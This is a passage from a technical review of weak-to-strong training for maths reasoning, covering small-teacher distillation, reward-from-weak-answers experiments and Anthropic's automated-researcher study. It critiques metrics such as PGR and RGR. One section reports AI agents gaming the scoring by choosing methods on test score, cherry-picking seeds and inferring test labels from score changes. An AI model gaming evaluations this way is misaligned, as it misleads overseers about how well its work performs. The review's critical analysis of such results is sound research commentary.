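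In Yang et al.'s MATH experiment, Gemma 2B also got about 90% of its answers wrong, but the student really was stronger than its teacher. Removing the wrong solutions improved the student, even though few solutions were left to train on. He et al. found no comparable benefit from replacing wrong solutions with correct ones, so their result probably does not extend to teachers as weak as Gemma 2B.

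## Long solutions from small teachers trained by reinforcement learning

In the experiments with controlled error rates, the teachers were more capable than the student. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, returned to teachers smaller than their students, but this time the teachers had learned by reinforcement learning to work through competition problems at some length. Yuan and colleagues posted the paper in May 2025 and published it in March 2026 at EACL, a European conference on computational linguistics.

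All the models come from Qwen2.5, Alibaba's family of open models. The teachers have between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters in the main experiments and 32 billion in some further comparisons. The students are Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which Alibaba had trained further on mathematics, and the general base models with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

### How the teachers learned

The teachers came ready-made from SimpleRL-Zoo, a public collection of models trained on MATH problems with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). In GRPO, the model makes several attempts at a problem, and a program gives each attempt a reward, typically 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each attempt then gets an advantage, which compares its reward *rᵢ* with those of the other attempts in the group:

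$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose a model tries the roommates problem eight times and reaches the correct answer, 25, twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. GRPO therefore requires a model that already succeeds some of the time. It also requires the correct final answer to every problem, but not a written solution.

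Each teacher wrote one solution of up to 4,096 tokens for each training problem from levels 3 to 5 of MATH. Yuan and colleagues then fine-tuned all of the student's parameters on these solutions. The main text gives five passes through the data, but the appendix gives ten. They tested full weak fine-tuning and a filtered variant that keeps only the solutions with correct final answers.

The experiment therefore uses gold answers twice, to reward the teachers during training and to filter solutions. Full weak fine-tuning skips the filter but still depends on a teacher trained with gold answers. Neither use would be possible in the situation that motivates this research.

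The teachers were probably also trained on many of the problems they later solved for the students. The standard procedure uses separate problems for training the teachers and generating the students' data. GRPO doesn't show a model gold solutions to memorise, but rewarding correct answers to a problem still makes the model more likely to solve it. The teachers' accuracy on the students' training problems may therefore be higher than their accuracy on the test.

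### Results for the 7B student

The scores below are for MATH500, the same 500-problem subset of MATH as in the earlier experiments.

| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Teacher accuracy | Student accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | – | 60.2% |
| 0.5B teacher, all solutions | 32.2% | 52.0% |
| 0.5B teacher, correct final answers only | 32.2% | 69.2% |
| 1.5B teacher, all solutions | 59.0% | 71.2% |
| 1.5B teacher, correct final answers only | 59.0% | 79.0% |
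| Trained with GRPO | – | 80.2% |

After full weak fine-tuning on the 0.5B teacher's solutions, the student scored almost 20 points higher than its teacher but solved 41 fewer problems than before training, a loss of about two and a half standard errors. Llama 2 70B on GSM8K also ended up worse despite beating a poor teacher by a large margin.

The 1.5B teacher was about as accurate as the untrained student, yet training on its unfiltered solutions raised the student's score by 11 points, or more than three standard errors. This result is the better evidence that a small teacher can help.

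Filtering added 17 points with the 0.5B teacher and eight with the 1.5B teacher. With the 1.5B teacher, it brought the student within six problems of the copy trained with GRPO, a gap too small to be meaningful on a test of this size. The abstract's claim that weak supervision recovers "close to 94%" of the gains from reinforcement learning is based on this student, so that result depends on having the gold answer to every training problem.

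Yuan and colleagues also report that this filtered training took one twenty-fifth as long as GRPO and gave an average score over five tests that was 2.92% higher in relative terms (50.76% against 49.32%). Besides MATH500, the tests are OlympiadBench (675 olympiad-level problems), Minerva (undergraduate questions in mathematics and science), AMC (40 problems from an American school contest) and GPQA (198 multiple-choice science questions). The average gives each test equal weight, so one AMC problem counts as much as 12.5 MATH500 problems. Most of the filtered student's lead comes from two more AMC problems and ten more GPQA questions. The GRPO copy did better on MATH500 and OlympiadBench, the two largest tests. Anyone repeating the method from scratch would also have to train the teacher by reinforcement learning, although that takes less compute for a 1.5B model than for a 7B one.

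### Signs of a format problem

The untrained 7B student scored 14.14% on 198 four-option GPQA questions, more than three standard errors below the roughly 25% expected from guessing. A lack of scientific knowledge alone would not explain a score that low, so the student probably often failed to give an answer in a form the scoring program could read.

Training on the 0.5B teacher's solutions doubled the student's GPQA score to 28.79%, which is roughly what guessing would give. It also nearly doubled the student's Minerva score, from 13.60% to 26.84%, although the teacher scored only 9.93%. The student's scores fell on the other three tests, from 60.2% to 52.0% on MATH500, from 25.63% to 16.30% on OlympiadBench and from 40.0% to 35.0% on AMC.

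The teacher's solutions may have caused both changes by teaching the student to finish with a readable answer, which helped most where it had been failing to do so, and by teaching it poor mathematics, which did harm elsewhere. If so, some of the gain from better teachers is also a gain in format, and the untrained scores understate what the students could already do. Unlike Yang, Ma and Liu (2024), Yuan and colleagues do not report the students' scores with a few worked examples in the prompt, which would help separate the effect on format from the effect on mathematics. Two further reasons for caution are that Qwen2.5's pretraining data probably included MATH problems and that Qwen2.5 models improve even when trained with random rewards.

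### The larger students

With the 14B and 32B students, the MATH500 results were as follows.

| Student | Untrained | Teacher | Teacher accuracy | All solutions | Correct final answers only | Trained with GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B | 62.2% | 1.5B | 59.0% | 70.2% | 76.0% | 80.6% |
| 14B | 62.2% | 7B | 77.8% | 80.0% | 80.8% | 80.6% |
| 32B | 60.4% | 1.5B | 59.0% | 70.2% | 76.0% | 82.2% |
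| 32B | 60.4% | 7B | 77.8% | 81.6% | 82.4% | 82.2% |
| 32B | 60.4% | 14B | 80.6% | 83.6% | 83.8% | 82.2% |

Every student beat both its teacher and its own score before training. On this test, the teacher mattered more than the student's size. After full weak fine-tuning on the 1.5B teacher's solutions, the 7B student scored 71.2%, and the 14B and 32B students each scored 70.2%. The 7B student's extra training in mathematics may have made up for its size, but that can't explain why the 32B student did no better than the 14B one.

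With the 7B and 14B teachers, filtering hardly mattered, and every student finished close to the GRPO copy. The teachers were within five points of that copy, so there was little gap to close. The students solved 11 to 23 more problems than these teachers, a lead of at most about two standard errors. They improved on the untrained models by far more, 18 points or above.

The 14B student trained on all of the 7B teacher's solutions has two sets of published scores. In the main results, it scores 80.0% on MATH500 and 57.5% on AMC, and averages 49.88% across five tests. In a later comparison of correct and wrong solutions, the same student scores 78.8%, 60.0% and 50.02%. The two sets may come from separate test runs, which would normally differ slightly because the students generated only one answer per problem, with some randomness.

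Yuan and colleagues' closest equivalent to a strong ceiling comes from students fine-tuned on LIMO, a small collection of carefully chosen solutions to other problems, rather than on gold solutions to the same problems. These students scored 70.4% (7B), 75.6% (14B) and 75.4% (32B) on MATH500. With unfiltered solutions from the 1.5B teacher, the 7B student did about as well and the larger two scored about five points lower. With filtered solutions, the 7B student scored almost nine points higher than its LIMO counterpart, and the larger two scored about the same as theirs.

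### Reasoning gap recovered

To express their results as a ratio, Yuan and colleagues replaced the strong ceiling in the PGR formula with the GRPO-trained copy of the student. They call the result the reasoning gap recovered (RGR):

$$\text{RGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{GRPO-trained student} - \text{teacher}}$$

For the 7B student trained on the correct solutions of the 1.5B teacher, this gives (79.0 − 59.0) / (80.2 − 59.0), or 94%. Several students scored above the GRPO copy, so it isn't a true upper limit.

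Yuan and colleagues describe RGR as the share of reinforcement learning's improvement that a student recovers. But the formula measures from the teacher's score, while reinforcement learning starts from the untrained student. These two baselines are close for the 1.5B teacher, at 59.0% and 60.2%, but far apart for the 0.5B teacher. After full weak fine-tuning on the 0.5B teacher's solutions, the 7B student has an RGR of 41%, even though the training lowered its score by 8.2 points. GRPO had raised the untrained model's score by 20 points, so the student recovered −41% of that improvement.

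RGR also shares a flaw with PGR. When the teacher scores higher than the GRPO copy, as the 7B teacher did on AMC, a lower student score gives a higher ratio.

| Model | AMC problems solved, out of 40 | Accuracy | RGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B teacher | 26 | 65.0% | 0% |
| 14B student, correct final answers only | 25 | 62.5% | 50% |
| 14B student, trained with GRPO | 24 | 60.0% | 100% |
| 14B student, all solutions | 23 | 57.5% | 150% |

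The student trained on all solutions scored below both its teacher and the GRPO copy, and its RGR is

$$\frac{57.5 - 65.0}{60.0 - 65.0} = \frac{-7.5}{-5.0} = 150\%$$

A difference of one problem changes RGR by 50 percentage points. The same student's RGR would be 100% with the score of 60.0% from the other set of results.

The accuracies of these four models are too close to rank them. The best and worst models are only three of 40 problems apart, or 7.5 points, and the standard error at 60% accuracy is 7.7 points.

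The failure on AMC also occurs on Minerva, where the 14B teacher scored 47.79% and the GRPO-trained 32B student scored 46.69%. Students trained on the teacher's solutions scored lower than both, at 45.59% without the filter and 44.85% with it, yet their RGRs are 200% and 267%.

Yuan and colleagues average the RGRs from the five tests, so these inverted values also affect the averages. The 14B student trained on all of the 7B teacher's solutions has an average RGR of 53%, although its average score (49.88%) is lower than its teacher's (50.47%). Calculated from the average scores, its RGR would be −14%. The 32B student trained on all of the 14B teacher's solutions has a lower average score (58.73%) than the GRPO copy (59.57%), although its average RGR of 135% makes it seem well ahead of reinforcement learning.

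### Reasoning training or a larger teacher

Yuan and colleagues also used Qwen2.5 base models without reinforcement learning as teachers. They conclude that a teacher's reasoning ability matters more than its size or accuracy. Their main example compares a 1.5B model trained with GRPO to a 32B base model, both teaching Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

| | 1.5B, trained with GRPO | 32B, base |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher on MATH500 | 59.0% | 60.4% |
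| Its student on MATH500 | 71.2% | 67.2% |
| Teacher on Minerva | 21.3% | 29.0% |
| Its student on Minerva | 37.5% | about 28% |
| Teacher on AMC | 27.5% | 42.5% |
| Its student on AMC | 52.5% | 40.0% |

The student trained on the small teacher's solutions also scored higher on OlympiadBench. Its 20-problem lead on MATH500 is about 1.4 standard errors, its five-problem lead on AMC is about 1.1, and its lead on Minerva is a little over two. No single test is conclusive, but this student scored higher on all four, and the small teacher is clearly no worse despite having about one twentieth of the parameters.

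The results are better evidence that a good teacher need not be large than that it need not be accurate. On MATH500, the test closest to the training problems, the two teachers' scores differed by only seven problems. The small teacher had also been trained by reinforcement learning on MATH problems, so it may have written correct training solutions more often than the 32B model did, despite their similar test scores.

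Besides changing how a model reasons, reinforcement learning trains it to stop at a clear final answer, because the scoring program can't reward an answer it can't find. A base model has had no such training. In one of the paper's examples, an untrained student writes a short Python program mid-solution and then makes up the program's output. A student that learns from a base model may pick up these habits. Yuan and colleagues also prompted the teachers differently, giving their smallest models a simple instruction to think step by step and larger models a chat format that asks for a boxed answer. To isolate the effect of reasoning, they could have compared students trained on equal numbers of correct, cleanly formatted solutions to the same problems from each teacher.

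### Gains that flatten as teachers grow

Yuan and colleagues report diminishing returns from increasing the size of teachers trained with GRPO. With the 32B student on MATH500, moving from the 1.5B to the 7B teacher raised the score by 11.4 points, while moving from the 7B to a 32B teacher added only 0.4. They conclude that weak teachers are often sufficient and offer better value.

But the teachers' own scores flatten in the same way.

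| Teacher trained with GRPO | Teacher on MATH500 | 32B student, all solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 59.0% | 70.2% |
| 7B | 77.8% | 81.6% |
| 14B | 80.6% | 83.6% |
| 32B | 82.2% | 82.0% |

The teacher's accuracy rises by 19 points from 1.5B to 7B but by only four from 7B to 32B, and the student's accuracy levels off at the same point. After reinforcement learning, then, Qwen2.5 models larger than 7B score only slightly higher on MATH500. A much more accurate teacher might still improve the student further. In the last row, the teacher is the student's own base model trained with GRPO, and fine-tuning the student on its solutions reproduced the teacher's score almost exactly.

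The 1.5B teacher was also not quite good enough. Without the filter, its 32B student solved 57 fewer problems than the 7B teacher's student, and with the filter it solved 32 fewer. Both gaps are at least two and a half standard errors.

### Fifty-five pairs of teachers and students

A larger study, *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026), gives a different picture of what makes a good teacher. The researchers had 11 reasoning models from several developers write long solutions to 5,000 maths problems, then trained five base models on each teacher's solutions, for 55 teacher-student pairs. They generated each teacher's solutions three times and trained each student separately on each version. They also had each student answer every test problem four times, so their scores are less noisy than those of Yuan and colleagues.

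The scores below are averages over four maths tests for some of the teachers, with Qwen2.5-7B as the student.

| Teacher | Parameters | Teacher accuracy | Student accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 30B | 92.3% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671B | 91.1% | 47.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120B | 88.3% | 40.7% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 4B | 87.3% | 51.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8B | 82.5% | 52.0% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 14B | 72.7% | 35.2% |
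| Magistral-Small | 24B | 71.0% | 47.6% |

GPT-OSS-120B was 17 points more accurate than Magistral-Small, but the student was seven points less accurate when trained on GPT-OSS-120B's solutions than when trained on Magistral-Small's. Across all 11 teachers, the rank correlation between the teacher's accuracy and this student's was about 0.05, where 1 means the two rankings match and 0 means they are unrelated. Parameter count predicted the student's accuracy no better. DeepSeek-R1 has over 160 times as many parameters as Qwen3-4B-Thinking but produced a worse student.

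In all 55 pairs, the teacher scored higher than the student it trained, so none is weak-to-strong in accuracy, and the study can't show whether a student will overtake its teacher. It does support the claim that size is a poor guide to a teacher's usefulness, and it limits what can be concluded about accuracy from the Qwen2.5 results. When the teachers came from one family and had the same kind of reinforcement learning, the more accurate ones generally produced better students. Among teachers from different developers, other properties of the solutions mattered more than accuracy.

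Yang, Lai and colleagues looked for those properties in the probabilities that the student, before training, gives to the teacher's text. A token's surprisal is its negative log probability, the same quantity that it adds to the fine-tuning loss. Its rank is its position in the student's list of possible next tokens, with 1 for the most probable. For a solution of *T* tokens, they define the rank-surprisal ratio as

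$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{rank}_k}{\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{surprisal}_k}$$

A low ratio means that the student gives the text a low probability but still ranks its tokens high. A token with probability 0.1 and rank 2 adds 2 to the numerator and 2.3 to the denominator, while one with probability 0.001 and rank 100 adds 100 and 6.9. The measure thus favours solutions that differ from what the student would usually write but are not foreign to it. Across the five students, the rank correlation between this ratio and accuracy after training averaged 0.86 in absolute value.

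The same data qualify Yang, Ma and Liu's suggestion, from the GSM8K experiments, that a model learns more effectively from text that resembles its own output. Magistral-Small's solutions were the most familiar to Qwen2.5-7B, with an average surprisal of 0.55, but the student did better with Qwen3-8B's, at 0.65. It did much worse with GPT-OSS-20B's, at 1.36. Some resemblance seems to help, but the most familiar text was not the best training material. Yuan and colleagues took all their teachers and students from the Qwen2.5 family, which may have made the teachers' solutions unusually suitable.

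### Longer solutions

Yuan and colleagues found that students also wrote longer solutions after training, and they take this as a sign that the students had learned to use more computation on a problem. The table gives the average solution length on AMC in tokens, with accuracy in brackets.

| Training | 7B student | 14B student | 32B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 883 (40.0%) | 644 (35.0%) | 600 (42.5%) |
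| GRPO | 1,122 (57.5%) | 1,003 (60.0%) | 1,121 (72.5%) |
| All solutions from the 1.5B teacher | 1,546 (52.5%) | 1,559 (47.5%) | 1,374 (52.5%) |

The students of the 1.5B teacher wrote the longest solutions but solved fewer problems than the GRPO copies, so the extra length doesn't seem to have improved accuracy. The extra length may also not be typical of their solutions. The models could write up to 32,768 tokens, so on a test of 40 problems, a single solution that reached the limit would add about 800 tokens to the average, which is more than any of the gaps in average length between these students and the GRPO copies.

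### Wrong answers only

Yuan and colleagues also trained students only on solutions with wrong final answers. On MATH500, the 7B student of the 1.5B teacher scored 70.2% this way, compared with 60.2% untrained, 71.2% with all solutions and 79.0% with correct ones only. The 14B student of the 7B teacher scored 78.2% and the 32B student of the 14B teacher 83.2%, both within three problems of the same student trained on all solutions. They conclude that a solution doesn't have to be correct to be useful, which agrees with Chandra and colleagues' finding that a teacher's ordinary wrong solutions did far less harm than deliberately flawed ones. They also claim, mistakenly, that the 7B student's average of 43.77% surpasses training on all solutions, which gave 45.57%. The wrong solutions were all to problems that the teacher had failed, so the training set was probably harder as well as less accurate.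 Most of the gain could come from learning how to lay out and finish a solution, which a student can learn as well from a wrong solution as from a correct one.

To illustrate what a student takes from a flawed teacher, Yuan and colleagues print several models' solutions to one problem. It asks for the number of sequences of *n* subsets of {1, 2, …, 10}, with *n* from 1 to 10, in which each subset contains the one before it. Only the last digit of the total counts as the answer. For a given *n*, each of the ten elements can enter at any of the *n* positions or never, which gives (*n* + 1)¹⁰ sequences. The total is therefore

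$$2^{10} + 3^{10} + \dots + 11^{10}$$

and its last digit is 5. The teacher found this sum but wrote that 5¹⁰ ends in 0 instead of 5, so its answer was 0. The student answered 5, and the researchers say that it kept the teacher's structured reasoning while correcting the arithmetic.

The student used the wrong formula. It noted that an element might never appear but still counted only *n* choices, so it added 1¹⁰ through 10¹⁰ instead of 2¹⁰ through 11¹⁰. The last digit was right by luck, because 1¹⁰ and 11¹⁰ both end in 1. The student therefore got full credit with a faulty method, while the teacher had used the right method and made one arithmetic error.

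## Using only the weaker model's answers or verdicts

In the experiments described so far, the student learned by imitating written solutions, usually the teacher's. Two experiments from 2026 left out the teacher's written solutions. In *Trust Functions*, the teacher supplied only final answers, which a program used to score the student's own attempts. In an experiment at Anthropic, the teacher supplied only verdicts on whether a given solution was correct. Shi and colleagues had also removed the written steps in one test, but their student still imitated the teacher's final answers.

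### Weak answers as rewards

The maths experiment in *Trust Functions* uses Alibaba's Qwen3 base models. A teacher with 1.7, 4 or 8 billion parameters gave one answer to each olympiad-level problem in the Omni-MATH collection. The researchers then trained a student with GRPO, the same method used to train Yuan and colleagues' teachers. They rewarded the student's attempts by comparing them with the teacher's answer, right or wrong, instead of the gold answer.

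The test used problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school contest in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Each score is an average over five runs.

### How a wrong reward differs from a wrong solution

The correct answer to the roommates problem is 25, but the teacher's solution gives 15. Fine-tuning on that solution makes the student more likely to answer 15, even if it would never have done so otherwise.

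With GRPO, the effect of the wrong answer depends on what the student writes. Suppose it makes eight attempts.

| Student's answers | Attempts rewarded | Effect on the student |
|---|---|---|
| 25 every time | None | All advantages are zero, so nothing changes |
| 25 six times, 15 twice | The two wrong ones | 15 becomes more likely (advantage 1.7) and 25 less likely (−0.6) |
| 15 every time | All eight | All advantages are zero, so nothing changes |

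The wrong answer does harm only in the second row, where the student sometimes makes the same mistake. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) calls a wrong label "active" if the student's own attempts can reach it and "inactive" if they can't. An inactive label wastes a training problem but doesn't train the student to give a wrong answer.

Rare mistakes can still be reinforced. If the student answers 15 only 1% of the time, there is about an 8% chance that at least one of eight attempts gives that answer. The students in this experiment went through their training problems 20 times, which makes 160 attempts per problem and raises the chance to about 80%. When only one of the eight attempts is rewarded, it has an advantage of 2.6.

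Rewarding a model for matching its teacher's answers is also much like applying Yang, Ma and Liu's agreement filter throughout training. Agreement was a much weaker sign of correctness on MATH than on GSM8K, so a weak teacher's answers to hard problems are likely to include many active wrong labels.

Studies that deliberately corrupt the reference answers disagree about how much the errors matter. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), training still worked well with 60% of the answers wrong. With 90% wrong, it did worse than training on one problem with a correct answer. The researchers made the wrong answers by randomly changing numbers and signs in the correct ones, so the student would probably never have given many of them.

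*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports a harsher test, in which the researchers replaced some correct answers with the model's own most common wrong answer. Performance mostly held up with 30% of the answers wrong. On MATH, a Qwen model held up with as many as 70% wrong, while a Llama model got worse at 50%. The Llama model's training reward was nearly the same however many answers were wrong, which suggests that it was learning to give the wrong ones.

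*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) disputes that this kind of training is robust, and attributes one earlier result to correct answers left in a dataset that was supposed to contain only wrong ones.

### A filter that needs gold answers

*Trust Functions* removes some of the teacher's wrong answers by training a small neural network to predict which answers are correct. The network takes the teacher's hidden state (the numbers from which it computes the next token) at the last token of the solution, and outputs a trust score between 0 and 1. The teacher's working therefore affects which problems the student trains on, even though the working is not in the student's training data.

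The researchers used the gold answers to mark the teacher's attempts at MATH problems right or wrong, and trained the filter on these marked attempts. They then applied the filter to Omni-MATH without further training. For the 1.7B teacher, a randomly chosen correct answer had an 83% chance of getting a higher trust score than a randomly chosen wrong one.

This approach assumes that gold answers exist for easier problems of the same kind, and that those problems are fairly similar to the new ones. A filter trained on chess puzzles was barely better than chance on multiple-choice questions, scoring 56% instead of 83%.

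The researchers also used gold answers to decide how many problems to keep. They counted the teacher's correct answers on Omni-MATH and reduced that number to allow for the filter's mistakes. This kept 416 problems for the 1.7B teacher, 543 for the 4B and 561 for the 8B. When gold answers to the new problems aren't available, they propose using a small labelled sample of those problems to choose the number, but they tested this only on chess.

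About 31% of the answers that passed the filter for the 1.7B teacher were still wrong. The selected problems were also unusually easy, with 83% coming from the two easiest difficulty bands, compared with 25% of the pool.

### Results on AIME

The scores below are percentages. Students in the same row trained on the same number of problems.

| Teacher | Student | Teacher's score | Untrained student | Unfiltered answers | Filtered answers | Gold answers |
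|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 4B | 4.27 | 10.9 | 19.6 | 22.0 | 22.9 |
| 1.7B | 8B | 4.27 | 18.9 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| 4B | 8B | 10.91 | 18.9 | 27.2 | 27.9 | 28.7 |
| 8B | 8B | 18.88 | 18.9 | 26.8 | 27.4 | 28.4 |

The paper measures success by recovery, the share of the gain from gold answers that a student achieves with the teacher's answers:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{untrained student}}{\text{gold-trained student} - \text{untrained student}}$$

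Recovery for the 4B student was (19.6 − 10.9) / (22.9 − 10.9), or 72.5%, with unfiltered answers and 92.5% with filtered answers. For the 8B students, it was 83% to 85% without the filter and 89% to 92% with it.

Recovery is a stricter measure than PGR here, because the students in the first three rows outscored their teachers before training. The untrained 4B student already has a PGR of 36%, and training on unfiltered answers raises it to 82%.

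The filter's effect is less certain than it looks from these percentages. It added 2.4 points for the 4B student but only 0.6 or 0.7 for the 8B students. In the paper's tests, a 0.8-point gap between filtered and gold answers was not statistically significant for the 8B students of the two smaller teachers, so gains of 0.6 or 0.7 points are probably no more reliable.

The paper calls a result "near-lossless" when the filtered and gold-trained students do not differ significantly. Two of the four pairs met this criterion, but the gold-trained student was ahead in all four. A non-significant difference doesn't show that two students are equally good.

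To select the "unfiltered" problems, the researchers grouped problems by difficulty, used gold answers to measure the teacher's accuracy in each group, and based the number drawn from each group on that accuracy. If they drew more from groups where the teacher did well, the unfiltered answers were more accurate than the teacher's answers as a whole, and the benefit of filtering looks smaller than it is.

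In the last row of the table, the 8B model trained on its own answers instead of a weaker teacher's. Without the filter, it gained 7.9 points, compared with 7.1 from the 1.7B teacher's answers and 8.3 from the 4B teacher's. A student can evidently make most of this gain without information from another model, as one would expect if training mostly elicits what it can already do. Qwen models are also known to improve with random rewards, so a run with random answers to the same problems would show how much the teacher's answers contributed.

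### A test with Llama

Because of this concern about Qwen, the researchers repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as the student, which earlier work had found much less responsive to random rewards. They used Google's Gemma 3 1B as the teacher and trained the filter on GSM8K. They trained the student on 500 MATH problems and evaluated it on the usual 500-problem MATH test.

| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Accuracy |
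|---|---|
| Untrained | 45.76% |
| Unfiltered answers | 42.96% |
| Answers the teacher gave the highest probability | 41.32% |
| Filtered answers | 51.08% |
| Gold answers | 51.72% |

The teacher scored 43.52%. With unfiltered answers, the student finished slightly below both its teacher and its own starting point. The loss of 2.8 points is within sampling error, but there is no sign of the large gains that the Qwen students made from unfiltered answers. Filtered answers gave a score 8.1 points higher than unfiltered ones, more than two and a half standard errors even if the two students' successes were unrelated. (The paper gives a recovery of 92.2% for the filtered student, but its scores work out to 89.3%.)

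The filter therefore mattered much more for Llama than for Qwen. About 95% of the answers it kept were correct, compared with about 69% for the 1.7B Qwen teacher. Model family is only one possible reason for the difference, because the Llama student had also already been post-trained and its teacher was almost as accurate as the student.

### Weak verdicts as labels

In April 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of the company's model Claude Opus 4.6 search for better ways to train a strong model with a weak one. The weak teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the strong student was Qwen3-4B-Base.

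In the maths task, the model reads a problem and a proposed solution, and only has to label the solution correct or incorrect. The teacher labels the training examples. The problems came from DAPO-Math-17K, a public training set, and a further test used AIME problems from 2024 and 2025.

The agents developed their methods on a different task, choosing the better of two chatbot replies. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days adjusting four existing methods for that task and reached a PGR of 0.23. After another five days, the agents reached 0.97. The researchers then applied two of the agents' methods to maths and coding, allowing changes to the settings but not to the methods. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding. The second had 0.75 on maths and made the student worse on coding.

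### How much the methods relied on the teacher

Some of the agents' methods ignored the teacher. One agent noticed that the most common answer to each maths problem was usually correct, so it could judge solutions without the weak labels. Anthropic disqualified such entries, which implies that the method with a PGR of 0.94 used the teacher to some extent, though it is unclear how much. Wen and colleagues describe five methods in detail, but the highest PGR among them on the chat task is 0.93, so the 0.97 method does not appear to be one of them.

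All five methods use the weak labels, but to very different degrees. One trains the student only on the half of the examples whose weak labels best fit patterns in the student's hidden states. Another treats each weak label as unreliable evidence and combines it with the student's prediction using Bayes' rule. This method has a PGR of 0.78.

For example, suppose the untrained student gives a solution an 80% chance of being correct, and the teacher labels it incorrect. If the teacher is right 60% of the time on correct and incorrect solutions alike, the revised probability is

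$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.4}{0.8 \times 0.4 + 0.2 \times 0.6} \approx 73\%$$

The teacher's verdict lowers the probability by only seven points, so the solution is still judged probably correct. If the teacher were right half the time, its verdict would change nothing. A student trained this way can achieve a high PGR mostly by learning from its own initial judgements, but only if those judgements are good. Wen and colleagues attribute the second method's failure on coding to its heavy reliance on the student's predictions before training, which were much weaker on coding than on maths.

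The PGR of 0.97 on the chat task is probably also too high. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so in effect they chose methods by test score. Some tried many random seeds and kept the best, and some worked out test labels from changes in the score. The maths result is better evidence because the agents had not developed the method on that task. But Wen and colleagues found that tricks specific to the maths data still worked on the AIME test, so success on that test does not rule out such tricks.

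### The trial on a production model

The researchers also tried one of the agents' ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system. The score rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. This trial used chat preferences rather than mathematics.

The two accounts of the trial differ on which method it tested. Anthropic calls it the agents' most effective method, but the technical report says it was the Bayes' rule method, whose PGR on the original chat task was well below the best. The trial therefore shows that one promising method did not carry over to a larger model, but it does not show whether the method that did best on maths would have.

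Wen and colleagues think the method failed because Sonnet 4's initial preferences between replies were too weak to correct the labels. The model had to choose A or B in a single token, and they suggest that letting it reason first might work better.

### What written solutions might add

Neither experiment shows whether written solutions are better or worse than answers or verdicts. The first used reinforcement learning on a few hundred problems with Qwen3 models, while Yang, Ma and Liu fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on thousands of solutions. A direct comparison would require fine-tuning the same student on the 1.7B teacher's solutions to the 416 problems selected for that teacher.

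The Anthropic result is even further removed from fine-tuning on written solutions. Many of the agents' methods depend on having only two possible labels, which makes it easy to revise a label or move it towards 50%. These methods have no obvious equivalent for a written solution, the same obstacle that Yang, Ma and Liu had found with the confidence loss. A student that judges solutions well could provide rewards for one that writes them, as Sun and colleagues' evaluator did, but the Anthropic experiment does not include that step.

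The AIME results show that a student can improve greatly without seeing any of the teacher's steps. But the student can learn from rewards only on problems it sometimes solves. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, found that after reinforcement learning with gold answers, Qwen2.5-7B still failed all four attempts at about 29% of its training questions. On such questions, a written solution would at least give the student steps to imitate.

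Zhang and colleagues tested whether a weaker model could supply those steps. The student was Qwen3-8B, and the weaker model was its base version, without post-training. When all of the student's attempts at a problem failed, the weaker model was given the correct answer and rewrote the attempts, and the student also trained on some of these rewritten solutions. The student averaged 65.55% over eight tests, compared with 63.75% with ordinary GRPO.

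Three more correct answers on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 account for 1.25 points of that 1.8-point lead. On the three largest maths tests, the student scored slightly lower than with ordinary GRPO. The method also changes the training objective in other ways, and a version of GRPO with some of the same changes but no rewritten solutions averaged 64.46%. The weaker model's text may have helped a little, but the experiment also used rewards based on gold answers, which a weak teacher alone could not provide.

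## Is training on gold solutions an upper limit?

Yang and colleagues describe the strong ceiling as the upper limit of what the student can achieve with its half of the gold data, and Yuan and colleagues call their GRPO-trained copy an upper bound. Students have exceeded both. Shi and colleagues report PGRs of 120.50% for Llama 3 70B on GSM8K and 126.83% for DeepSeek 67B on MATH. The MATH figure rose to 134.15% after a second round of relabelling, which they tried only with DeepSeek. If a student can exceed the ceiling, the ceiling is a baseline, and a PGR of 100% doesn't show that the student has reached its limit.

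### How far students pass the ceiling

An average over all the threshold combinations in the second stage removes the advantage of picking the best student by test score.

| Student and test | Strong ceiling | Average second-stage student | Best second-stage student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, GSM8K | 80.36% | 80.6% | 81.50% |
| Llama 3 70B, MATH | 33.2% | 31.9% | 35.2% |
| DeepSeek 67B, GSM8K | 75.66% | 71.4% | 72.94% |
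| DeepSeek 67B, MATH | 19.6% | 19.7% | 21.8% |

In two of the four rows, the average student almost exactly matched the copy trained on gold solutions, and in the other two it fell short. Even the best students beat that copy's score, the ceiling, by only a little. The student with a PGR of 134.15% scored 22.4%, which is 14 problems, or about 1.1 standard errors, above the ceiling. On the larger test of 5,000 MATH problems, the best of ten second-stage DeepSeek students scored 21.3%, about 1.5 standard errors above the ceiling of 20.12%.

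The RGRs above 100% rest on similarly small margins. Qwen2.5-32B, trained on all of the 14B teacher's solutions, has an RGR of 187.5% on MATH500. The GRPO copy solved only eight more problems than the teacher, and the student solved seven more than the copy.

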